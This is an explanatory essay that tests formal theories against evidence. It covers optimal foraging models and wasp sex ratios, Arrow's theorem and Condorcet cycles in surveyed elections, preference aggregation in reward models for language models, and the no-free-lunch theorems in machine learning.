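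The theorem failed in another seven studies, but Nonacs could not tell whether the animals stayed too long or left too early. The 19 studies that found overstaying covered pigeons, guinea pigs, bluegill sunfish, bats and fruit flies, among others. Some flies stayed in a tree up to 25 times as long as predicted, a far more serious mistake than staying 9 minutes instead of 4. If the theorem were only imprecise, the errors would go both ways, so Nonacs concluded that it leaves out something important.

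One possible explanation for overstaying is the risk of predation. Nonacs simulated an animal that must eat enough to survive while avoiding predators that lie in wait. The longer it has fed in a patch without being attacked, the more likely the patch is to be safe, and each journey carries a 5% risk of death. The animal that survives best in this simulation stays longer than the marginal value theorem predicts, especially when it has plenty of energy in reserve. Consistent with this, blue jays in one experiment overstayed more when they had eaten beforehand. But many of the animals in the survey lived in laboratories without predators, so the explanation applies to them only if they kept habits that protect them in the wild.

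Impatience may also contribute. Stephens describes experiments in which animals choose a small reward now over a larger one slightly later, even when waiting would earn them more in the long run. An animal with this preference will also be slow to leave a patch, because staying brings food sooner than traveling to the next one. In 2019 Gary Kane and colleagues tested rats on both kinds of problem and found that a single model of impatience explained each rat's behavior in the two tasks.

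People overstay too. In 2015 Sara Constantino and Nathaniel Daw had volunteers pick apples from virtual trees whose yield fell with each harvest. The volunteers left a tree sooner when the orchard was richer, as the theorem predicts, but on average they stayed longer than was best. Nora Harhen and Aaron Bornstein argued in 2023 that overstaying can be rational for people who are still learning what kinds of patches exist, because they have good reason to give less weight to uncertain future rewards.

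### Assumptions that birds violate

The theorem also assumes that animals search a patch at random and that their success declines the longer they stay. *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models* (Dunning, 1990) compared the theorem's assumptions with how birds feed and found that birds break these two most often. The two are connected, because a bird that searches at random covers some of the same ground twice and so finds less and less. A bird that works methodically across a patch keeps finding food at a steady rate until it reaches the end, so it has no reason to leave early. Dunning knew of no study that had shown birds searching a patch at random. Hummingbirds at a large artificial feeder face no decline until the feeder is empty, so their feeding there can't be used to test a theorem about when to leave a declining patch.

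A successful prediction can be misleading. A bumblebee usually starts at the bottom of a flower spike, works upward and leaves before reaching the top. The lowest flowers tend to hold the most nectar, and one researcher took the pattern as confirmation of an optimal foraging model. But bees do the same on spikes where the bottom flowers do not have the most nectar, and after experimenters reversed the usual order. They even do it when collecting pollen, which is most plentiful at the top. The bees were following a fixed routine, and the prediction came true only because that routine suits the usual arrangement of nectar.

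Other animals forage by better rules than the simplest model suggests. Alan Kamil and colleagues gave blue jays a rich food source that always ran out after a fixed number of prey, and a poorer one that never ran out. The number stayed the same for each bird for up to two months. The best rule was to count the prey and switch after the last one. The jays seemed to combine counting with a second rule, leaving after a run of unsuccessful searches. This did slightly worse than counting alone in the experiment, but a bird that only counted would miss any extra food if the number ever went up.

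### Right direction, wrong amount

Stephens and John Krebs, who led the belt experiment, tabulated 125 studies of the two models and found only 11 that unambiguously matched a quantitative prediction. About 64% of the studies did not set out to test one, so the success rate was 11 out of roughly 45. The prediction that animals prefer more profitable prey did much better. Russell Gray, a severe critic of foraging theory, found support for it in over 75% of the relevant studies.

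Gray dismissed that success as trivially obvious. Thomas Schoener replied that it hadn't been obvious to ecologists before the theory existed, when they still disagreed about whether animals were selective at all. Both points have some merit. Almost any theory in which animals prefer to get more food in less time predicts that they will favor profitable prey, so the result is poor evidence that animals maximize their long-term rate of food intake.

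Stephens accepts this and argues that the two predictions that succeeded are also the two that should survive changes to the details of the models. Any animal that maximizes its intake rate will stay longer in a patch when travel takes longer, whatever the exact shape of its gain curve. The all-or-nothing rule, however, holds only if the animal never varies its choices. Theorists could have ranked these predictions by reliability before testing them, by changing the assumptions one at a time and seeing which conclusions remained.

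### Failed models and their repairs

When a foraging model fails, researchers usually change the currency or add a constraint and try again. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked this habit throughout evolutionary biology. They argued that biologists assumed every trait was an adaptation and, when one adaptive explanation failed, looked for another without considering that the trait might be a by-product of how the body develops. UC Santa Cruz's account compares this procedure to a computer program that returns to its first step whenever the answer is not "optimal", so anyone who runs it for long enough will find an adaptive explanation.

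Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, compared the repairs made to foraging models to the epicycles that astronomers once added to planetary orbits, which made the predictions very accurate while the earth stayed wrongly at the center. Their main example was Cowie's experiment, in which great tits stayed longer in each patch than the theorem predicted. When Cowie allowed for the different amounts of energy the birds used in searching and traveling, the predictions no longer differed significantly from the observations. Pierce and Ollason objected that he should have measured those amounts experimentally before concluding that the birds foraged optimally.

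They also questioned whether evolution solves problems. While the eye was evolving, its structure and its use to the animal were both changing, so there was never a fixed task for which selection could find the best design. Biologists can also always find some function for which a given behavior is optimal. In the terms used earlier for models of choice, a theory that allows any currency and any constraint has almost no restrictiveness.

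John Maynard Smith had largely conceded this last point in 1978, when he wrote that biologists assume optimality and test particular hypotheses about what a behavior is for. Pierce and Ollason replied that there can then be no evidence for optimal foraging itself. They are right, but the research is still useful because it tests specific hypotheses. "Great tits maximize their net rate of energy intake in this aviary" is a definite claim that can fail, and often has. In a reply published alongside Pierce and Ollason's attack, Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel argued similarly that fitness has an exact meaning in each specific model, even though biologists use the word loosely in conversation. They agreed with some of the paper's later criticisms, particularly about the difficulty of analyzing foraging. King and Marshall's *Optimal foraging* accepts the criticisms of the narrow theory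 but defends a broader version, in which the best behavior also depends on an animal's condition, its enemies and its competitors.

The broader version is more realistic but also more flexible, so much depends on how researchers revise it when a prediction fails. Patrick Meire and Anton Ervynck's 1986 study of oystercatchers, which open mussels by hammering or stabbing them, is a good example of how to do this. They found that the largest mussels the birds opened gave the most energy for the time spent. The birds should therefore have preferred mussels more than 50 millimeters long, but they mostly ate ones between 30 and 45. The calculation had left out the time birds wasted on mussels they attacked but failed to open. Including it lowered the predicted size to about 50 millimeters, which was still too large. Meire and Ervynck then noticed that many large mussels were encrusted with barnacles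 and that the birds never attacked those. Once they excluded the encrusted mussels, the model predicted roughly the sizes that the birds ate.

The researchers could check each new assumption without looking at which sizes the birds preferred, by watching how often a bird failed to open a shell and counting the mussels with barnacles. Their revisions therefore differ from the program that Gould and Lewontin described, despite the resemblance. The first revision also failed, so revising the model did not guarantee a fit. The final model makes a new prediction, that birds on a mussel bed without barnacles should choose larger mussels.

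Later work on oystercatchers added the risk of bill damage as another constraint. The ecologist Isabel Smallegange describes birds that specialize in hammering and avoid large, profitable cockles for this reason. If she is right, birds that pry shells open should avoid these cockles less. King and Marshall report that birds that hammer mussels have a 40% to 50% higher intake rate than birds that stab them, and that such differences can lead individual birds to specialize in different prey.

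Changing the currency can also produce new predictions. An animal that maximizes its average intake should not care whether its food supply is steady or variable. But suppose a small bird needs 12 seeds to survive a winter night and can choose between a certain 10 seeds and an even chance of 5 or 15. Only the gamble gives it a chance of surviving. If it needs 8 seeds, it should take the certain 10. A bird that minimizes its risk of starvation should therefore switch from caution to gambling as it gets hungrier. Thomas Caraco and colleagues found this switch in yellow-eyed juncos in 1980. Early results for another bird, the bananaquit, suggested that the switch might not occur in every species.

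Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, proposed a less persuasive repair, which replaces optimization altogether. In their model, an animal needs some minimum amount of food and chooses the option that can fall furthest short of its estimate and still provide that minimum. Suppose the animal has an hour left and needs 60 units of energy. It expects 4 units a minute where it is and 5 in another patch, but moving uses 20 units. Moving should gain it 280 units and staying only 240. The animal stays anyway, because it would still get its 60 units if its current patch yielded 75% less than expected, whereas moving would provide enough only if the new patch yielded no more than 73% less.

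Carmel and Ben-Haim counted 26 tests of the marginal value theorem. In 19 of them, animals stayed in a patch longer than the theorem predicts, as Carmel and Ben-Haim's own model says they should. Four matched the theorem and three fitted neither model. But 24 of the 26 had already appeared in Nonacs's survey, so the pattern was known before they built their model. They also couldn't measure the animals' minimum needs, and without them the model predicts that an animal will overstay but not by how much. Nonacs and Dill had earlier objected that theories of this kind make no testable predictions. Carmel and Ben-Haim's model does make one, but it is much less precise than the theorem's.

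### Sex ratios in wasps

Optimality models in this part of biology have their best quantitative record on a different decision, how many sons and daughters to produce. In most species, selection favors equal investment in the two sexes. If males were rare, the average male would have more offspring than the average female, so parents who produced extra sons would have more grandchildren. This advantage would last until males were no longer rare. In 1967 the biologist William Hamilton showed that this argument fails when brothers compete with each other for mates.

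Suppose several wasps lay their eggs in one place, their offspring mate there, and only the daughters fly away. A lone mother needs just enough sons to mate with all her daughters, and every further son takes the place of a daughter. When two mothers lay equal numbers of eggs, a son can also mate with the other mother's daughters. If s is the fraction of sons among one mother's eggs and r the fraction among the other's, the first mother's success is proportional to

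(1 − s) + [s / (s + r)] × (2 − s − r)

The first term counts her daughters. The second counts all the females that her sons mate with, which is their share of the males multiplied by the number of females. Neither mother can gain by changing her own fraction when both produce one quarter sons, so this is a Nash equilibrium between animals that have never thought about each other. With n mothers, the equilibrium fraction of sons is

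s = (n − 1) / (2n)

This gives 25% sons for two mothers and 40% for five, and approaches 50% as the number of mothers grows. For a lone mother it gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to mate with her daughters. Inbreeding lowers the figures slightly, to 21% for two mothers.

In the early 1980s John Werren tested the theory on *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs in the pupae of flies. Lone mothers produced roughly one son for every ten offspring, and the share of sons rose with the number of mothers much as the formula predicts. The theory also predicts that when a wasp lays on a pupa another wasp has already used, most of her eggs should be sons if she adds only a few, because the first wasp's many daughters will need mates, but she should produce more daughters if she adds many. Werren's wasps adjusted their broods this way.

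Edward Allen Herre found similar agreement in fig wasps. A mother crawls into a fig, lays her eggs and dies there, so Herre could open the fruit and count the mothers. The share of sons rose with the number of mothers. For the same number of mothers, species with more inbreeding produced fewer sons, as the corrected theory predicts.

Foraging models rarely have conditions as favorable as those for wasp sex ratios. A wasp's success here depends on matings and daughters, which are much closer to evolutionary fitness than energy per minute is. The mother has a simple way to control the sex of her offspring, because fertilized eggs become daughters and unfertilized ones become sons. Mating takes place in a small space where a biologist can count all the wasps involved. Mistakes also cause larger losses. A lone wasp that produced half sons instead of one tenth would have 50 daughters from every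 100 eggs instead of 90, a loss of 44%, compared with 8% for the animal that stayed 9 minutes instead of 4. Even so, the fit varied. Herre later compared fig wasp species and found that their sex ratios came closest to the optimum for the numbers of mothers that each species met most often.

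## Do real elections show the trouble that Arrow's theorem allows?

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem concerns rules for combining people's rankings into a group decision. Unlike foraging models, which predict what an animal will do, it guarantees only that something can go wrong. Some political theorists, following William Riker, conclude from it that the idea of government by the will of the people is incoherent. Whether real elections support that conclusion depends on voters' actual preferences, which the theorem doesn't specify.

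### Arrow's conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the five conditions in their modern form. They apply to any rule that turns each person's ranking of the options, with ties allowed, into a group comparison of those options.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings |
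| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no person whose strict preferences the group always shares |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y |

Arrow proved that with at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, no rule meets all five.

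Comparing the options two at a time by majority vote meets every condition except social ordering. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785 that such votes can fail to rank the options consistently.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle. No option beats each of the others head to head, so there is no Condorcet winner.

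The Borda count avoids cycles by awarding points for positions, but it violates independence. With three options, a first place earns two points and a second place one. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, give an example in which 60% of voters rank the options A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. For every 100 voters, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40, so B wins although 60% of voters prefer A to B. If the 40% move C to last place, A's total rises to 160 and A wins, even though no voter has changed the order in which they rank A and B.

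A voting rule fails one of Arrow's conditions if it would violate that condition for even one conceivable set of ballots. Majority voting therefore fails the social ordering condition, even if no real electorate ever produces a cycle. The theorem covers only rules that use rankings, so it may not apply to rules that use grades or strengths of preference.

### How often random voters produce a cycle

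To get a frequency, someone has to add an assumption about voters. The traditional one is that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the others. Three voters can then rank three candidates in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, of which 12 produce a cycle, or 5.6%. As the number of voters grows, the probability approaches

1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088

or 8.8%. If the three head-to-head results were independent coin flips, two of the eight possible combinations would be cycles, which gives the 1/4. The second term appears because the results are linked. A voter who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, which works against a cycle.

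More candidates make cycles more likely. In *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, Pandit and Cutrone (2023) simulated elections with 10,000 random voters. Majority comparisons failed to produce a ranking in 27% of elections with four candidates and 69% of those with six.

These figures depend on an unusual electorate, in which every head-to-head contest is nearly tied. Among 10,000 random voters, the average winning margin is only about 80 votes. If each voter instead had a 52% chance of preferring A to B, A would win more than 99.9% of the time. In a large electorate, even a slight shared leaning decides most head-to-head contests, and majorities that result from shared opinions rarely form a cycle.

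### Single-peaked preferences and McKelvey's theorem

Suppose five housemates vote on a thermostat setting. Their favorite temperatures are 17, 18, 20, 21 and 23 degrees, and each likes a setting less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The middle voter's favorite, 20 degrees, wins a majority vote against any other setting, because the housemates who favor 20, 21 and 23 prefer it to anything lower, and those who favor 17, 18 and 20 prefer it to anything higher.

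Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority comparisons always produce a ranking when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. When three options lie along a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. In Condorcet's example, each option is somebody's last choice, so no arrangement of A, B and C along a line makes all three voters' preferences single-peaked.

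The protection disappears when options differ in more than one way. Suppose three legislators vote on how to divide $90, and each cares only about their own share.

| Proposal | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 | Who prefers it to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | $30 | $30 | $30 | – |
| First | $45 | $45 | $0 | 1 and 2 |
| Second | $60 | $0 | $30 | 1 and 3 |
| Third | $0 | $10 | $80 | 2 and 3 |

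If legislator 3 controls the order of votes, she can raise her share from $30 to $80 in three majority votes. In the 1970s Richard McKelvey proved a much more general result, often called the chaos theorem. When policies vary along two or more dimensions, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, unless the voters' favorite policies are balanced around a center in a way that rarely happens.

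Real legislatures do not wander like this. In 1981 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why they were so stable, and the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast answered that legislatures' rules prevent the wandering. For example, committees limit which proposals reach a vote, and the final vote is often between the amended bill and the status quo. Under that last rule, legislator 3's final proposal would lose to the equal split, which legislators 1 and 2 both prefer. Legislators can also look ahead, like the woman who escaped the money pump by refusing a trade.

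McKelvey's theorem proves that a path of majority votes exists, but following it takes a skilled agenda-setter and short-sighted colleagues. Stable laws don't prove that majority preferences are free of cycles, because the rules that keep laws stable would also hide any cycles. To detect cycles, researchers need to know how people rank the options.

### Evidence from 253 elections

In 2014 Adrian Van Deemen reviewed the research on how often cycles occur and concluded that the question was still unsettled. Barbaro and Kurella attributed this mainly to a lack of reliable data. Most results came from simulations or from non-political elections, such as those of academic societies. They found only two earlier national elections in which a cycle was likely, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016.

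Barbaro and Kurella therefore used surveys taken after 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. About 424,000 respondents had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, then checked which party or candidate in each pair a majority preferred. To see whether chance had affected the results, they drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents and repeated the analysis.

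Every parliamentary election had a Condorcet winner. The only presidential election without one was Peru's in 2011, and 74% of the resamples for that election had no cycle. Applying the Peruvian survey's weights, which correct for underrepresented groups of voters, removed the cycle from the main result and from all 10,000 resamples. A January 2025 working paper by Barbaro and Kurella had reported one exception among the 253 elections, but the published version concludes that none of them had a robust cycle.

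They also looked for cycles below first place. Of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates in the elections, only five formed a cycle. At the 8.8% rate for random voters, about 710 would have.

The Dutch election of 2017 illustrates why cycles are so rare even in close contests. Among 938 respondents, the conservative VVD led the left-wing GreenLeft by 376 to 368, and the centrist D66 led the VVD by 342 to 327. Both margins were small, but a cycle would have required GreenLeft to overtake the VVD while the VVD overtook D66. Only people who ranked GreenLeft first, the VVD second and D66 last would push both results in the required direction. They made up 5% of the sample, since few people prefer both a left-wing party and a right-wing party to the one between them.

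About 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over those three parties. No large electorate meets Black's condition exactly, but an approximate version seems to be enough, even though most electorates are not one-dimensional. Barbaro and Kurella needed three dimensions to describe the ratings in 49% of elections and two in another 34%. McKelvey's theorem concerns every possible policy, but voters choose among only a few parties, which leaves far fewer opportunities for a cycle.

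The surveys cover parties and national candidates, not policies or local races. They omit elections in which respondents rated only two candidates, including most American ones. A few results were uncertain. In Iceland's 2003 election, about 11% of the resamples contained a cycle, partly because many respondents gave several parties the same rating.

Ranked ballots from real elections provide a separate check. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council election, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon head to head, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah, and Worlobah beat Arab. *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune 2021) describes it as the first known American political election without a Condorcet winner. Voters could rank only three of the five candidates, so complete ballots might have removed the cycle. But a 2022 Oakland school board election also had a cycle, even though voters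 could rank every candidate. According to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023), researchers had previously checked hundreds of ranked-choice elections and found only the Minneapolis cycle.

### Simulated violations of independence

Independence violations look far more common than cycles, at least in simulations. Pandit and Cutrone tested 13 voting rules on elections in which every possible tally of the rankings was equally likely. The table shows how often four of them broke one of Arrow's conditions with 10,000 voters. Plurality ranks candidates by first choices alone. Ranked pairs accepts majority results from the largest majority to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle.

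| Rule | Condition it breaks | Three candidates | Four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority comparisons | Social ordering | 6.3% | 24.1% |
| Ranked pairs | Independence | 75.9% | 98.7% |
| Borda count | Independence | 84.1% | 99.9% |
| Plurality | Independence | 100% | 100% |

The two kinds of violation are not comparable. Whether there is a cycle depends only on the ballots in one election, but Pandit and Cutrone tested independence by comparing each election with others. For each pair of candidates, they generated 500 random elections in which the same number of voters preferred the first to the second, and they counted a violation if the rule ranked the pair differently in any of them.

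Ranked pairs ranks the candidates exactly as majority comparisons do whenever there is no cycle, which is the case in about 94% of the three-candidate elections here. Its 76% violation rate therefore includes many elections without a cycle. The simulation counts a violation when different ballots could have changed the result, even if no one in the election itself had cause to complain.

Some paradoxes also occur more often than others. In *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, Brandt, Geist and Strobel (2016) studied rules that can elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest and found that this possibility has no practical relevance. They found that another paradox, in which removing losing options changes the winner, occurred frequently under various assumptions about voters.

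### Spoilers and strategic voting

Most countries elect leaders by rules that violate independence rather than by majority comparisons, and voters sometimes get a worse result because of it. In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes while Ralph Nader received more than 97,000. If Nader's supporters would have voted without him in the race and preferred Gore to Bush by even a small margin, his candidacy changed who became president.

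Ranked ballots reduce this problem but do not remove it. Alaska filled a seat in Congress in August 2022 by instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) uses the ballot records to show that the Republican Nick Begich would have beaten either rival head to head. But Begich had the fewest first choices and was eliminated first, and the Democrat Mary Peltola then beat the Republican Sarah Palin. If Palin had not run and voters had kept the same preferences, Begich would have won.

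This trouble is uncommon in real elections. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found only eight elections in its database with any flaw of this general type. In four of them, the only flaw was that some voters could have got a result they preferred by ranking a compromise candidate above their real favorite. In one Oakland mayoral election, 2,400 voters who preferred Rebecca Kaplan to Jean Quan could have made Kaplan the winner this way.

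A stranger problem occurs more often in Scottish local elections, which fill several seats at once. *Single Transferable Vote and Paradoxes of Negative and Positive Involvement* (2024) found that in 99 of 1,100 elections, adding ballots that ranked a losing candidate last could have given that candidate a seat. One case required 483 extra ballots, so voters are unlikely to notice this defect in the rule.

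In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved an impossibility theorem about strategic voting. If a rule always picks a single winner and three or more candidates could win, then either one voter is a dictator or somebody will sometimes do better by voting insincerely. In the earlier Borda example, the 60% who prefer A can elect A by ranking B last instead of second, even though they prefer B to C. B's total then falls from 140 points to 80, and A wins with 120.

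Begich was the Condorcet winner among Alaska's voters, so any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner would have chosen him. Arrow's theorem therefore did not make his defeat inevitable. The economists Eric Maskin and Amartya Sen have argued for such rules, and the rarity of cycles supports their case. Under the existing rules, the candidate who won the head-to-head comparisons in Barbaro and Kurella's surveys became president in 79% of presidential elections. In Mexico in 2000, Vicente Fox won the presidency although he lost to each of his main rivals in the survey comparisons.

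But voters might rank candidates less honestly under a new rule, and this could create cycles that honest rankings would not. The theorem shows that every ranked rule has a weakness, but how much that weakness matters depends on how often voters cast the ballots that trigger it.

### Training AI on many people's preferences

AI developers face a version of Arrow's problem when they train a language model on the judgments of many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses to a prompt. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y), to predict these choices. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula:

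P(y preferred to y′) = exp r(y) / [exp r(y) + exp r(y′)]

Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to this process and concludes that no method of combining people's rankings can meet all the conditions. That is correct, but like the original theorem, it doesn't show how often the trouble occurs. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls such results "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for AI. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an enormous range of responses and changes as developers collect more data.

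*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that the standard method of training a reward model ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and the training data include every pair equally often. The reward model will give B the highest score, although most people prefer A. Without C, A would score highest. Adding or removing a response that nobody ranks first can therefore change which one the model learns to produce, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) also argues. This failure of independence doesn't require a cycle.

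Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, deal with cycles. They prove that, leaving ties aside, some set of scores can match every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Scores can't match a cycle, because r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A) is impossible. They then prove that with n responses and at least three people, the probability of a cycle is at least

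1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A cycle is therefore almost certain when there are enough responses.

This second result also depends on an assumption about how people form their rankings. In Liu and colleagues' main model, each response has a positive weight within fixed limits. Each person builds a ranking by repeatedly picking one of the remaining responses, with probabilities proportional to their weights. If one response has weight 9 and another has weight 1, a person prefers the first with probability 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. In a panel of three, the majority will still prefer the lower-weight response about 3% of the time. A long list of responses has many pairs in which this can happen, and some of these reversals will form a cycle.

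A much larger panel would almost never make that mistake. In this model, the share of the whole population that prefers one response to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If all the weights differ, the population has no cycles, and a reward model can represent its preferences perfectly. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a fixed number of people about an ever longer list. They are a real difficulty for anyone training on a small panel, but they are not evidence that the public's preferences are cyclic. (If the weights are all equal, every comparison is a tie in the population, as in the traditional voting calculation.)

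*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analyzed 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous AI models. It found some cycles among the 20 models, though the overall rankings mostly agreed with the site's ordinary scores, which allow no cycles. These cycles don't settle the question, because the votes compare models across many different prompts rather than responses to the same one.

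Two other studies used the UltraFeedback dataset, but neither measured disagreement among people. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built cycles from the dataset by switching criteria, for example judging one pair of responses by honesty and the next by helpfulness. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) used Llama 3 models as judges to look for inconsistent preferences.

Cycles can be very frequent when the "voters" have little in common. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures of performance, such as accuracy, speed and length of output, as voters ranking language models. It searched many combinations of three measures and found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects on a standard knowledge test. Accuracy and speed do not share a left-right scale that would help prevent cycles. People's rankings of chatbot responses might resemble the rankings by these measures or those of Dutch voters. Finding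 out would require large numbers of people to compare at least three responses to the same prompt, because small panels produce cycles by chance.

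## Did the no-free-lunch theorems predict how learning algorithms perform?

In the 1990s computer scientists proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that every learning algorithm does equally well on average if all learning problems are equally likely. The traditional estimate of how often majorities form a cycle makes a similar assumption about combinations of rankings. A few general-purpose designs have since replaced specialized ones in much of machine learning, although many people had taken the theorems as proof that nobody could build a good general-purpose learning algorithm.

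### Wolpert's theorem in a toy case

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives examples with correct labels, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and must then label new ones. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, measured error only on inputs outside the training data. The average of this error over every possible way of labeling the inputs is the same for all algorithms, and it is 50% when there are two labels.

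Suppose an island has red, blue and white berries, and each kind is either safe or poisonous. Two learners find out whether the red and blue berries are safe and must predict whether the white ones are. One predicts that the white berries are the same as the blue ones, and the other predicts the opposite.

| Red | Blue | White | Copying learner | Reversing learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | Right | Wrong |
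| Safe | Safe | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |
| Safe | Poisonous | Safe | Wrong | Right |
| Safe | Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong |
| Poisonous | Safe | Safe | Right | Wrong |
| Poisonous | Safe | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Safe | Wrong | Right |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong |

Both learners are right in four of the eight cases, and so is any other learner. For each way of labeling the red and blue berries, exactly two rows of the table match, and those rows give the white berries different labels. Any prediction is therefore right in one row and wrong in the other.

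*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves the general result in the same way. If all labelings are equally likely, the training data contain no information about the label of any other input. With k possible labels, every learner is therefore wrong on those other inputs (k − 1)/k of the time on average, which is 90% for ten labels.

The theorem applies even to cross-validation, the standard way of choosing between learning algorithms. A researcher holds back part of the data, tests each algorithm on it, and picks the one with the fewest errors. Wolpert showed that "anti-cross-validation", which picks the algorithm with the most errors, does just as well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems.

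### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar theorem about search algorithms, which try one input after another to find a high or low value of some function, such as the shortest delivery route. Let d be any sequence of values that a search might find in its first m steps. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

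where each sum runs over all possible functions f. So if we average over all functions, an algorithm that always climbs towards higher values finds a peak no faster than one that always descends. The proof assumes finite numbers of inputs and values, and counts only the inputs that an algorithm has not tried before.

Suppose each of ten boxes either contains a coin or is empty. If all 1,024 arrangements are equally likely, every unopened box has a 50% chance of containing a coin, whatever the opened boxes contained, so no order of opening the boxes is better than any other.

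A later version of the theorem gives the exact condition for this. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that if the functions in a set are equally likely, all search algorithms perform equally on it if and only if the set is closed under permutation. That is, shuffling the values of any function in the set gives another function in the set. With ten boxes, only 2,047 of the roughly 10³⁰⁸ possible sets of arrangements have this property. Sets of practical problems are unlikely to have it either. Shuffling the heights of all the points on a map of the Alps would not produce anything that looks like a mountain range, so a method designed for real landscapes can beat random search on them.

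### The advice drawn from the theorems

Researchers have often taken the theorems to mean that each kind of problem needs its own algorithm. Gómez and Rojas (2015), in *An Empirical Overview of the No Free Lunch Theorem*, write that a general, highly predictive algorithm "is not feasible". According to *What are the no free lunch theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, some people have argued that fully general intelligence is impossible and that worries about it are therefore overblown. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* replies that the same argument would apply to the human brain, which works in the real world.

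The theorems do not support the milder advice either. An algorithm designed for berries also averages 50% over all labelings, so specialization does not improve that average. The advice depends on a further assumption that real problems differ so much in structure that an algorithm suited to one kind will do badly on another. Only evidence about real problems can show whether that is true.

Wolpert and Macready accepted that no practitioner faces a uniform distribution of problems. They recommended building any known structure of a problem into the algorithm, and warned against generalizing from an algorithm's success on a few sample problems.

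Gómez and Rojas compared eight common algorithms on six real datasets from fields such as medicine and finance. Naive Bayes, which assumes that the features of each example are independent, had the lowest average accuracy. Stacking, which combines the predictions of several other algorithms, had the highest, although it was rarely the most accurate on any single dataset. Gómez and Rojas concluded that real problems probably belong to a special subset of all possible problems.

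They also tried deep neural networks on these small datasets. On a set of 2,000 examples with ten classes, networks with more than five layers and no preliminary training were only 10% accurate, which is no better than chance. They suggested that deep networks might not be worth using on data that lacks the several levels of structure found in pictures. But deep networks could do better on small datasets with better training. By 2022 a single transformer, the type of deep network behind modern language models, had achieved the best results yet on small tables of data, according to Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*.

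### Why most possible problems have no pattern

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list of results can produce them.

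Simple counting shows that nearly all strings are like the coin tosses. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 programs shorter than n − k bits, and each program produces at most one string. The fraction of strings that can be shortened by more than k bits is therefore less than

(2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1) / 2ⁿ < 1/2ᵏ

Fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in 10³⁰ by more than 100 bits.

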